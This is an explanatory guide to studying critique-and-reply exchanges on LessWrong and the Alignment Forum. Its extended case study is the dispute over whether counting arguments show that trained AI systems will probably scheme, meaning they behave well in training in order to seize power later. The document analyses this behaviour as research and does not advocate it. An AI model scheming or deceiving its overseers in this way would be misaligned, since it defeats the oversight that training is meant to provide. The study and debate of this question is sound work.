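# Learning research judgment from public critique-and-reply exchanges on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

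## What these exchanges are and how the two forums work

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where researchers publish arguments about how to keep advanced AI systems safe and others publicly dispute them. For example, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out to debunk an argument about scheming from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. A scheming AI behaves well in training as a strategy to gain power later for other goals. Carlsmith thanked them in the comments for pushing back and wrote that it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming were all bogus, but he denied that Belrose and Pope had covered the main ones.

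A critique-and-reply exchange is a post that makes or attacks a claim, together with the replies, counter-replies and later reviews it drew. Such exchanges preserve what people thought before anyone knew who was right, which textbooks mostly leave out. They could therefore serve as practice material for research judgment, which is the skill of telling, before the outcome is known, which claims, problems and methods will hold up or prove worth working on. Researchers also call it research taste, which LessWrong's *Research Taste* page defines as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". A student deciding in 2023 whether to work for two years on a new and unproven technique was exercising research judgment, which is much harder than explaining in 2026 why the technique went the way it did.

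### How an exchange differs from peer review

At a journal, an editor picks a few reviewers, who read the manuscript in confidence and often take months. The author has to satisfy them to be published, and readers usually see only the finished paper. On the forums, a post goes live at once, critics volunteer, and anyone can read their objections under the text. The Forum's founders intended this, and AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of a 2021 set of answers for newcomers, lists immediate publication, distributed rating of quality and easy linking as the reasons for preferring a forum to journals and conferences.

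Neither forum guarantees that a post will get a competent reader. A post on a fashionable subject may draw dozens of critics in a day, while a careful post on a dull subject draws none. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, argues that forums avoid the slowness of established venues but don't certify quality, and that trends and hype determine which work gets attention. The founders' remedy is to pay reviewers. Reviewers stay anonymous and their discussion stays confidential while a paper is under review, and the journal publishes their names by default if the paper is accepted. The journal also plans to let people nominate themselves to review a particular manuscript, which is close to how the forums work.

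A forum author is also free not to answer. No editor requires a response, and the post stays up even if the best objection to it goes unanswered. Silence is therefore poor evidence of whether the objection succeeded. The author may have conceded privately, never seen the comment, or decided that answering wasn't worth the time.

### Who may post where

LessWrong is the older and larger site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well, and AI is only one of its subjects. Anyone can open an account, but moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before it appears. They hold newcomers who write about AI to an especially high standard, according to the site's guide for new users. Rejected submissions go on a public page, without the username, so others can check the moderators' decisions.

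The Alignment Forum dates from 2018 and is much more selective than LessWrong. The LessWrong team runs it on the same code and database. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment without review and promote other people's writing to the Forum. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member. In a discussion titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator explained that the team accepts almost no applications and instead sends invitations in rounds, using the applications as one input. Non-members can submit a post to the Forum for review, or publish it on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it.

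Everything that appears on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but the same post can have different comments on each site. The Alignment Forum version shows comments by its members and any others that they or the administrators promoted, while any LessWrong user can comment on the LessWrong version.

In March 2026 the LessWrong team rewrote its rule about machine-written text. The old rule was in practice a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very unevenly on established ones. The new rule requires authors to put any text that a language model wrote or substantially edited into a marked block that names the model. An automatic detector rejects posts that break the rule, including those of established users. Light editing is exempt, and so is research help if the author writes the sentences. The team reasoned that a critic who asks an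 author "why are you so confident of this?" learns nothing if the author never wrote the sentence and, on rereading, doesn't believe it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the wording would force him to label several of his widely read posts. The moderators looked at the posts he linked and told him they were fine, and he suggested rewording the policy.

### Votes, edits and deletions

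Each post and comment has a karma score. An upvote is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this" and a downvote the reverse. Users with more karma have more voting power, and anyone can cast a strong vote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. Posts from the Alignment Forum also show a second score, next to an omega symbol, that changes only when people with voting rights on the Forum vote. This description comes from LessWrong's FAQ, parts of which the team says are out of date.

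Comments have had a separate agreement score since 2022, so a reader can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. The score doesn't affect karma or how prominently the site displays the comment. Posts have no agreement score. A comment's two scores can differ widely. In the thread that announced the system, one critic of it reported plus eight for karma and minus nine for agreement, and found the combination impossible to interpret. Another user noticed a comment that a single vote had taken to minus ten. A low agreement score on a comment with few votes may therefore reflect one influential person's opinion, and even a large score shows only what voters believed at the time, not whether they were right.

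Authors can change a post or comment after others have answered it. Many mark the change with the word "Edit", but this is a courtesy and some forget. Moderators can also edit posts, mostly to repair formatting. A user with more than 50 karma can moderate comments on their own personal blog posts, and a user with more than 2,000 karma can also do so on their own posts that the site has moved to its front page. These users can delete a whole thread, leaving no trace in the comment section, and ban a person from all their posts. A public log records deletions and bans, but these powers still make a comment section with no serious objections slightly less reassuring.

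### The annual Review

Early votes reward whatever excites people on the day. To correct for that, users of LessWrong go back each winter to the posts of the previous calendar year, when every post is between one and two years old. LessWrong calls this annual Review "kind of like our site's peer review process". It runs in three phases:

1. For about two weeks, users cast preliminary votes. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
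2. For about a month, people write reviews, which are comments that look back on the post and assess it. A post needs at least one.
3. For two more weeks, users vote on what remains, and the team relies heavily on the result in choosing a "Best of LessWrong" list.

In the most recent completed round, which RobertM announced in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), each voter had 500 points. A vote of strength n uses n(n+1)/2 points, so strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, and a voter who votes strongly on everything will run out. RobertM, a member of the site's team, describes himself as one of its more sceptical members about the Review, but he defends it. He argues that most inquiry on LessWrong does not allow quick decisive experiments, and that even where people can run machine learning experiments, it is often unclear how much the results bear on the question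 that prompted them. Somebody therefore has to go back and check whether the exciting posts still make sense.

The Review covers only a small share of LessWrong posts. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026) reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Of the nominated posts, 196 (about 4 percent of the year's posts) got a review and a positive vote total, and 50 made the final list. There were 94 reviewers and 363 voters. Most exchanges therefore have no later verdict, and the lack of one does not count for or against the post.

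The Review also leans towards praise. One user pointed out that a single review, however hostile, qualifies a post for the final vote, so the first person to review a bad post helps it. Another proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that were popular but wrong. Someone replied that anyone can get such a list by comparing the original votes with the Review's results. That seems right, but a reader can't learn from a falling score what the mistake was. The team does try to keep dissent visible by showing a line from critical reviews beside the winning posts. According to *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*, the team also extended the discussion phase because the leading posts had not had enough thorough evaluation.

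Some authors review their own posts. In the review round for 2022's posts, Lee Sharkey won a $100 prize for reviewing his own post about sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside a neural network. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed "Reward is not the optimization target", a much-disputed post about what AI systems learn from training, among the top twenty posts in that round's preliminary vote.

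### Two terms for reading a disagreement

A crux is a point on which a person would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter tried to find an opponent's crux by asking which of two things they doubted: that an AI would learn to reason towards goals if people trained it directly on tasks that demand such reasoning, or that people would ever train an AI that way. If being persuaded on either point would make the opponent drop their objection, that point is a crux. Otherwise their crux is something else, and further argument about training tasks won't change their mind.

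A person passes an ideological Turing test by stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts the statement as their own. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Another commenter on the same essay told the authors they had basically no chance of passing if they meant to rebut the kind of counting argument the commenter liked, but allowed that other people make the simpler argument the essay attacked. An essay can therefore fail the test with one opponent and still describe another's view accurately.

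### The three disputes and the machine learning behind them

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Engineers train it by feeding it examples, measuring how far each output is from the one they wanted, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeats this adjustment many times, using a few randomly chosen examples at each step.

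Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data equally well. Similarly, five points on a straight line also lie on any number of wiggly curves, which differ from the line elsewhere. Inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to produce some of these solutions rather than others, and how the network handles new inputs depends on it.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts without a correct answer to copy, and a scoring procedure returns a number, the reward, that determines how strongly training reinforces the behaviour. Scheming, which some researchers call deceptive alignment, is hard to rule out here because a schemer that behaves well during training can earn exactly the same reward as an honest system. Which one training produces therefore depends largely on inductive bias.

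The first dispute is about a counting argument, an inference that an outcome will probably have a property because more of the possible outcomes have it than lack it. Here the possible outcomes are the AIs that training might produce, and the property is scheming. The two sides disagree about whether such a count is evidence of anything.

According to shard theory, reinforcement learning gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in certain contexts. Its defenders and critics disagree about whether a system comes to want reward itself, and about a plan for training an AI to care about diamonds.

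A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They hope each item will match a concept people can recognise. The dispute is over whether sparse autoencoders do anything useful that a simpler baseline, such as a linear probe, cannot do as well. A linear probe is a basic classifier that detects one chosen property in a model's internal activity.

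## Choosing an exchange and assembling the whole record

Most forum posts make poor practice material, because nobody knowledgeable disputed them or because the claim was too vague for anyone to show it wrong. An exchange deserves several evenings of study if it passes four tests:

1. The author stated a claim definite enough to turn out wrong.
2. At least one critic knew the subject.
3. The author answered, and preferably the critic answered back.
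4. Enough time has passed for later evidence to bear on the claim.

A number helps make a claim definite. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) had put it at about 25 percent if people use ordinary methods to train a goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme. Both figures are definite enough to argue with, though they are not directly comparable because Carlsmith's depends on that condition.

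A critic may know only part of the subject. Carlsmith wrote in his reply to Belrose and Pope that SGD's inductive biases are not his area of expertise, so his comment deserves more weight on the logic of counting arguments than on how networks learn. Neither a thank-you nor a promise to respond later qualifies as an answer from the author.

How long to wait depends on the claim. A year or two is often enough for a claim that a new technique works, since other groups will have tried it by then. Claims about AIs that nobody has built can take much longer. The counting exchange is weak on this test because in May 2026, more than two years after Belrose and Pope's essay, people on LessWrong were still arguing about how much evidence, if any, a count of possible AIs provides.

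### Old or recent, theoretical or experimental

Old exchanges come with later evidence, and sometimes with a participant's public change of mind. But a reader who already knows how a dispute ended will find the losing side's mistakes obvious, and will learn little about spotting such mistakes in advance. It is best for readers to pick an old exchange whose outcome they don't know, and to write down a judgment before reading the later reviews.

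Nobody yet knows the outcome of a recent exchange, so the reader's judgment is a real forecast. The participants are also more likely to answer a question. But the reader may wait years to find out who was right. It is sensible to work mainly on old exchanges and follow one or two recent ones.

Experimental disputes usually produce a result sooner, although it may answer a narrower question than the one people were arguing about. Theoretical disputes need no code or equipment and are good practice at finding hidden assumptions, but some never end. Carlsmith, whose report is itself mostly theory, rates theoretical arguments about scheming as only "somewhat useful", saying they can guide experiments and offer some evidence where data is lacking. He was more hopeful in his reply to Belrose and Pope, where he wrote that these arguments had received so little direct attention that working through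 them might bring comparatively fast progress.

Readers who mainly want to test their judgment should probably start with experimental disputes. The counting exchange is almost entirely theoretical, but it is good practice in assembling a record because its pieces are so scattered.

### Finding the pieces

The first document to read is the text being criticized. Belrose and Pope quote the counting argument from page 17 of Carlsmith's report, which is part of a summary. The full treatment starts on page 95 and runs for about two pages, so a reader who checks only the quoted page will miss it. The essay may also be criticizing a second source. When one commenter called its version of the argument a strawman, another participant replied with a passage from a talk by Evan Hubinger. Carlsmith describes Hubinger's work as the main exception to the neglect of scheming as a topic. The transcript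 of the talk belongs in the record too.

The next things to collect are drafts and memos, which authors tend to mention in opening lines, acknowledgements and footnotes. Searching for "draft", "memo" and "retreat" can help find these mentions. Belrose and Pope mention that Carlsmith commented on an early draft, so their published essay already contains an answer to him, and his public comment is at least the second round of the exchange.

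Comments need to be sorted by time because forums usually put popular ones at the top. Under the copy of Belrose and Pope's essay on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a separate site with its own users and votes, Hubinger's comment from 1 March 2024 appears above a question that a user called Larks asked two days earlier. A reader could easily assume that Larks had seen Hubinger's comment. Time zones cause smaller confusions about dates. Turner's memo, listed in the inventory below, was posted at 2:31 a.m. UTC on 5 March, when it was still 4 March in California.

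An opening line such as "Crossposted from" means there are other copies to look for, each with its own comments. One copy can also supply details missing from another. Saved versions of forum pages often lack the commenters' names. In one saved version of the LessWrong thread, for example, Carlsmith's long reply is anonymous, but the same text appears on the EA Forum under his name, with the date and time.

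Under each post, LessWrong lists later posts and comments that link to it. The list omits discussions that don't link to the post, and in a saved page it stops on the day of saving, so finding follow-ups also requires searching for the title and the authors' names. Many links are weak evidence if they all lead back to the same few remarks. One commenter on Turner's memo linked to a string of earlier comments, then warned readers not to be impressed by the quantity, because the links were not independent evidence and the conversation was just "very diffuse".

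### The counting exchange in order of date

- **November 2023.** Carlsmith's report, about 120 pages long, appears as a preprint. Carlsmith (2023), in *New report*, announced it on the EA Forum on 15 November. *New report* is also on LessWrong, and the original is on his website.
- **Around December 2023.** Carlsmith reissues the report on LessWrong as a series of shorter posts, *Scheming AIs*, to make its sections easier to cite and comment on. The post with sections 4.1 and 4.2 contains the counting argument, and there are copies on the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. A later instalment, Carlsmith's *Speed arguments against scheming* (2023), came out on 8 December, so the counting post probably dates from shortly before that.
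- **February 2024.** Carlsmith gives a talk of about 45 minutes on the report. The video and transcript are on the EA Forum.
- **Before 27 February 2024.** Belrose and Pope circulate a draft. Carlsmith and Turner both read it.
- **27 February 2024.** The essay by Belrose and Pope goes up on the EA Forum at 23:03. Other copies are on LessWrong, on the Alignment Forum and on the AI Optimists blog, where it originated.
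- **28 February to early March 2024.** Most of the comments arrive. On the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett posts a critique at 00:57 and Belrose answers twelve minutes later. Carlsmith copies his LessWrong reply there at 05:16. The longest argument, which involves Hubinger, Turner and the essay's authors, is on LessWrong.
- **5 March 2024.** Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a PhD on reinforcement learning, posts *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. ("X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity.) It is a lightly edited memo that he wrote for a retreat, and it has its own long comment thread.
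- **March to September 2024.** The list of links under Belrose and Pope's essay on LessWrong includes a post of 11 March about Nick Bostrom's case for AI doom, an episode of the AXRP podcast from 7 May and a dialogue on deceptive alignment from 25 September.
- **8 October 2024.** Will Howard picks the essay for the EA Forum's curated posts, more than seven months after it appeared. Another critical comment arrives three days later.
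- **Winter of 2025 to 2026.** LessWrong's annual Review covers the posts of 2024. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, reviews Turner's memo, and a second reviewer responds partly to her. Both reviews are in the comments under the memo.
- **May 2026.** A LessWrong post on counting arguments in general opens with links to the essay and the memo. Its author explains how their view differs from Belrose and Pope's in a comment below the post, where a search of the post itself would not find it.

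### What goes missing

Public threads often continue arguments that began in private. One critic of Belrose and Pope wrote that discussions with them and with Turner had not settled the matter, and that the comment was for the benefit of third parties. Turner thanked people for dozens of conversations at his retreat, none of which is on record. He also offered to rebut any particular argument for doom in person, but would not commit to answering comments.

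Some answers were postponed or moved offline. On LessWrong, one of the essay's authors told Carlsmith that there was no time to respond to every point, suggested talking in person and offered to "report back" afterwards. The same comment mentioned plans for a philosophy essay on the principle behind counting arguments, and the post promised a sequel on inductive biases. Each promise deserves its own line in the inventory, marked open until it is fulfilled, because a reader who overlooks it may mistake a postponed answer for a concession.

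Truncation is easier to notice. Alignment Forum pages shorten long comments and add a "read more" link, which doesn't work in a saved page. In a saved copy, Carlsmith's reply breaks off in its second paragraph, before he says what he thinks of the objections to counting. Most of what remains is thanks and encouragement, so he seems far more persuaded than he was.

Saved pages can also lose lists, quotations and pictures. Hubinger asked readers to find the faulty step in a short argument, but one saved version of the LessWrong thread is missing all the steps. The Alignment Forum version has the steps but cuts off the end of his solution, so a reader needs both. One reply is in ROT13, a simple letter-swapping cipher that people use to hide spoilers, so a keyword search won't find it.

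Some answers exist on only one site. When Barnett copied his critique to LessWrong, he noted that he had already received a reply on the EA Forum. Belrose and Pope answered Carlsmith on LessWrong but not on the EA Forum, where a reader who saw only his comment would conclude that they had ignored him. Hubinger left only a short summary on the EA Forum and sent readers to LessWrong for the rest.

Edits are harder to spot if the author doesn't label them. Turner labelled one "EDIT 3/5/24" (5 March, the day he posted the memo) but left another unlabelled. The page for the audio edition of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* preserves an older opening, in which Turner wrote that Belrose and Pope's draft had contained additional material and that he really liked it. The current opening doesn't mention this material. Podcast pages, newsletters and web archives are good places to look for older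 wording. Most unlabelled edits are harmless, though. Carlsmith's reply has at least two slips on the EA Forum that aren't in the LessWrong version, presumably because he corrected them after making the copy.

The most misleading gap in the record of this exchange comes from changes made to the essay after the draft. On LessWrong, Turner defended the essay against Hubinger by pointing to a mistake that he believed it had exposed. He then reread the passage and found that it had changed a lot since the draft. He judged the new version weaker because the draft had explained the mistake clearly, while the published essay left readers to work it out. One author was sorry to hear this, but rejected Turner's narrower diagnosis and maintained that the whole style of reasoning was at fault. Turner had thus spent part of the thread defending an argument that other readers could not clearly see in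 the published essay, and that at least one of its authors did not quite hold.

If a commenter credits a post with a point that isn't in it, the commenter may have misread the post or seen another version. In this case, part of the draft survives because Turner quoted it at length in his memo, with the authors' permission and after light editing. Anyone who uses those passages should cite them as Turner's edited extracts from a draft, because they are not evidence of what Belrose and Pope chose to publish.

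## Restating an argument, with the counting argument for scheming as the case

Once a reader has the record, the first step is to write out the argument and the critique as numbered premises that lead to a conclusion. The premises should come from the authors' own texts and keep every "if" and "provided that". Most arguments also rely on an unstated premise, which the reader should add and mark as an addition. The reader then puts each objection next to the premise it challenges. If an objection fits nowhere, either it concerns a different argument or the restatement lacks a premise.

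An argument is better restated from its original source than from a critique, because even good critics quote what they need for their criticism. In the counting exchange, for example, Carlsmith expresses serious doubts in his report about the argument that his critics quote.

### Carlsmith's strict argument

Carlsmith compares AIs that would all earn high reward in training but want different things. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which the AI's results count in training. One AI might want the coins, another might want something that always came with them in training, such as round gold objects, and a third might want the reward itself. A schemer has some other long-term goal, perhaps making as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects coins only as a means to power.

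The argument that schemers are the likeliest result goes as follows:

1. An AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals and still earn high reward, if scheming is a good strategy for achieving them.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. (Added) Training is about equally likely to produce any one of these AIs.
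5. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith's list ends at premise 3, which is only about how many AIs of each type are possible. The conclusion is about which type to expect, so the argument needs another premise to connect them. One possibility he considers is that all these AIs suit the training process equally well. Another is that training favours some of them, but since nobody knows which, we should treat them as equally likely. He calls the move from the count to the conclusion the "strict counting argument", and writes that it's not yet clear to him how to make sense of it.

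Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with Bob, who went out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Nobody knows which food he prefers. If he was equally likely to choose any restaurant, he probably ate Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food and ignore the Chinese restaurants, however many there are. Someone who doesn't know his tastes might therefore do better to spread their probability over cuisines than over restaurants. Training might similarly favour or disfavour schemers as a type. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still has some relevance, because a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to include a very good one.

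A count also doesn't account for how strongly a process selects among the possibilities. Factories make working cars even though almost every arrangement of car parts isn't one. Carlsmith uses made-up numbers to show how quickly selection can outweigh a large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million. But the steps have to select against schemers in particular, and whether they would is a large part of the disagreement.

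### The hazy argument, which he actually relies on

What moves Carlsmith is a looser argument, which he calls the "hazy counting argument":

1. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, assuming that scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, unless there is some additional story about why training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

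The conclusion is much weaker than the strict argument's, because "substantial weight" can be well below 50 percent. The number of possible goals still matters, but only as a reason to take scheming seriously. Carlsmith contrasts scheming with an AI that performs well in training because it wants its developers to get raises. That could happen too, but he wouldn't give it significant weight, since it depends on one peculiar goal.

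A restatement should record how confident the author is in the argument, and Carlsmith expresses both doubt and confidence. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like a better way to break it into parts that people could analyse. He also suspects that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously. Yet he writes that something close to the counting argument accounts for a substantial portion of his belief in schemers and underlies many of the more specific arguments. He describes the hazy version as mainly a move towards agnosticism about what training favours. He says his overall estimate of 25 percent comes from his gut.

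The "if" in premise 2 of the strict argument also matters, because Carlsmith spends many pages doubting that scheming would be a good strategy. For example, training might keep changing a schemer's goals even while it plays along, in which case scheming would not protect them. Far fewer goals would then give an AI a reason to scheme, and both counting arguments would be much weaker, even without any objection about probability.

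### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope begin their attack by building an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A network overfits when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones, as a student does who has memorized the answers to last year's exam. Their parallel argument runs:

1. A network needs to implement a fairly specific function to do well on new data.
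2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new data.
3. So there are more networks that overfit than networks that generalize.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

People once believed something like this. Belrose and Pope write that before the rise of deep learning, it was common to assume that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points would inevitably overfit.

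They count the possible functions for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible additions. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one of these answers to each addition, like a completed answer sheet. There are 19,999^100,000,000 such functions, or about 10^430,100,828.

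The training set contained 992 additions. Each of them fixes one answer and so divides the number of remaining sheets by 19,999. That leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992), or about 10^430,096,561, sheets that get every training example right. The exponent has barely changed, and nearly all the remaining sheets give nonsense answers to additions outside the training set. Using logarithms, the share that gets more than half of those additions right is very roughly one in 10^185,000,000. If training picked one of the remaining sheets at random, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition, but the networks did generalize to additions outside the training set.

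The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, provided the training settings are adjusted for width in a particular way.

Someone defending the count might reply that networks can't represent all those bad functions, so nobody should have counted them. Belrose and Pope answer with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who "poisoned" networks by training them to fit the training data while also rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. In one test where guessing would score 50 percent, they scored below 53 percent, while networks trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5 percent.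 The poisoned networks' weights also tended to be quite close to those that SGD finds, so bad solutions exist nearby, but ordinary training does not reach them.

All of this challenges premise 4 of the strict argument, the added premise about equal chances. Belrose and Pope can grant that possible schemers outnumber possible non-schemers and still deny that training will probably produce a schemer. The parallel is a good objection because it has the same form as the counting argument, and its premises don't need the proviso that scheming is a good strategy. It doesn't prove that the conclusion about schemers is false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It also works only if counting an AI's possible goals is enough like counting functions, which several commenters later disputed.

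### The principle of indifference

Premise 4 relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability if there is no reason to think that some are favoured. Belrose and Pope argue that the rule is false in general. They say it works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often, so its success there is no evidence that it works for anything else.

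Their more serious complaint is that the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who divides every question into "it happens" and "it doesn't" will give everything a probability of 50 percent, and someone who treats every orientation of a die as equally likely will expect it to land on a corner or an edge.

A footnote in their essay names a famous example, Bertrand's paradox. Draw a circle and fit a triangle with three equal sides inside it, so that its corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three reasonable methods of drawing it give three answers:

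- **Pick two endpoints at random: 1/3.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the other endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle.
- **Pick a random point along a radius: 1/2.** Draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. It is longer than a side only if the point lies on the inner half of the radius.
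- **Pick a random midpoint inside the circle: 1/4.** The chord is longer than a side only if its midpoint falls within a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which set to use. Without knowing how the chords are drawn, a person has no basis for choosing one.

Scheming raises the same problem. A person who spreads their probability evenly over the four types of AI in the coin example gives schemers 25 percent, which matches Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence. Spreading it evenly over individual goals gives schemers nearly all of it. One could also count functions, as in the addition example, or settings of the network's weights. Carlsmith acknowledges part of the problem in a footnote, where he writes that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and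 that he uses "count" as a loose substitute for a proper measure, meaning a rule for how much weight each part of the space gets.

If the principle of indifference fails, so does the strict argument, unless someone can use what is known about training to defend equal chances. Belrose and Pope say the hazy argument fails too, because it applies the same principle to an even vaguer set of "ways" an AI could develop. In their parallel, there seem to be lots of ways to overfit, so overfitting deserves substantial weight, yet a great deal of evidence shows that networks mostly generalize. This parallel is less damaging, because a person can reasonably give a possibility substantial weight and then learn that it didn't happen. The hazy argument also explicitly allows for an additional account of what training favours.

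### Whether an AI has a separate goal

The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could spread our probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The restriction would then allow us to count schemers but not overfitting networks, so the two counting arguments would no longer be parallel.

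Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they still try to answer this defence. They use "goal realism" to mean the idea that an AI's goals are fundamental in this sense. This idea fits naturally with a picture in which an AI has a slot containing its goal and a separate engine that would pursue whatever goal was in the slot. They hold "goal reductionism" instead, the view that an AI learns many habits that are active in particular contexts, and that talk of goals is a way to summarize the resulting behaviour.

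One of their reasons is that an engine able to serve any goal would have to store a great deal of information that is useless for its current task, and training tends to produce something more specialized. They also use an imaginary hospital system to illustrate how something inside a system can look like a goal without the whole system cleverly pursuing it. The hospital system generates many operation plans with a language model, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the plan with the lowest score. It seems to have the goal of avoiding lawsuits. But if it searches through more and more plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to find odd ones that fool the scoring component, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

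Another reason draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, given that snapping at either catches the same meals. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no exact fact about what the frog aims at. They think evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations frogs are likely to meet, and that SGD's task is similarly manageable. This is more convincing for frogs than for schemers, because the behaviour that worries people is what an AI does when it has a real chance to seize power, and, as Carlsmith points out, nobody can safely include that situation in a test.

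In a comment under the essay, Belrose called the section on goals "an argument in the alternative", a lawyers' phrase for a fallback that matters only if the main argument fails. Anyone who already rejects the principle of indifference can skip the section, so refuting it would not save the counting argument. In the restatement, this objection therefore belongs on a separate branch, under "if a restricted version of the principle survives". Belrose added that she and Pope had not meant to deny that goals are a good way to describe some AIs.

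### From "no support" to "very unlikely"

Belrose and Pope draw two conclusions, which a restatement should list separately. The first, stated in their title, is that counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom. The second, that the probability of scheming is 0.1 percent or less, is a much stronger claim. Rejecting a bad argument only returns people to the probability they held before they heard it, so someone who started at 10 percent should go back to 10 percent.

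To get from the title to the last paragraph, the essay needs something like these further premises:

1. No other argument gives much support to scheming.
2. (Added) Without such support, the probability of scheming is very low, or there is strong evidence against it.

On premise 1, Belrose and Pope discuss the argument from simplicity. If training prefers simple solutions, schemers might have an advantage because almost any goal will do for them, including a very simple one. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous. If it just means "likely", nobody can use their ordinary sense of simplicity to work out what is likely. If it refers to networks' actual inductive biases, we need to know what those biases are. As another parallel, they point out that a network could overfit in a very simple way, by giving the same answer to every new question, yet networks generalize.

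Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on simplicity either. But his report also makes arguments about the path training takes. In one of them, an AI happens to pick up an ambitious long-term goal because pursuing it leads to good performance. Once the AI understands that people are training it, the goal gives it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith thinks counting plays a part here too, so the attack on counting would weaken this argument without answering it. Belrose and Pope don't discuss it separately.

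On premise 2, they give reasons to think that inductive biases work against scheming. Modern networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Finally, the part of the brain that handles language doesn't scheme, and they consider it a better comparison than the abstract models that they believe inspired worries about scheming.

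These are the only points in the essay that count against scheming itself rather than against arguments for it. They could be very important, since they would supply the additional story that the hazy argument calls for. But Belrose and Pope state them in a few sentences and leave the details to the promised sequel, which is weak support for a figure as low as 0.1 percent.

A reader can therefore accept most of the attack on counting and still reject the number, as Matthew Barnett did in his critique of Belrose and Pope's essay. He found the strict counting argument very weak and the hazy one weak, but thought it was too early to be so confident about future AI systems. He also objected to "no evidence" in the title. Belrose replied that the phrase was fine for a negligible amount of evidence.

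### Reporting an argument is not endorsing it

Probably the most common mistake in restating is to credit an author with an argument that they only report. Belrose and Pope's essay makes this mistake easy. Near the top, they introduce the strict argument with "In Carlsmith's words". The words are his, but on the page they quote from, he also writes that the argument he gives most weight to doesn't jump from the count to the conclusion. Belrose and Pope discuss that one, the hazy argument, only after the overfitting parallel, the principle of indifference and the section on goals. They say there that Carlsmith had stressed it in his comments on their draft, but someone who stops reading earlier will believe that his 25 percent estimate rests on the strict argument.

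The reverse mistake is to say that Carlsmith rejects counting arguments, since he relies on a vaguer version of the one he doubts. A fair one-sentence restatement is that Carlsmith sets out the strict argument, doubts that the count alone justifies its conclusion, and still thinks the large number of possible schemer goals is a reason for serious concern.

Belrose and Pope's account differs from Carlsmith's original in two smaller ways. They end their quotation of premise 2 with an ellipsis, which omits the condition that scheming must be a good strategy. They also say that, under the argument they are criticizing, a non-schemer's motivations "must be benign by definition". But Carlsmith's non-schemers include AIs that want the wrong object or the reward itself, and he says outright that non-schemers aren't necessarily aligned. The strict argument still fails once both differences are corrected,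 but a reader who relied on the essay would misunderstand what Carlsmith was comparing.

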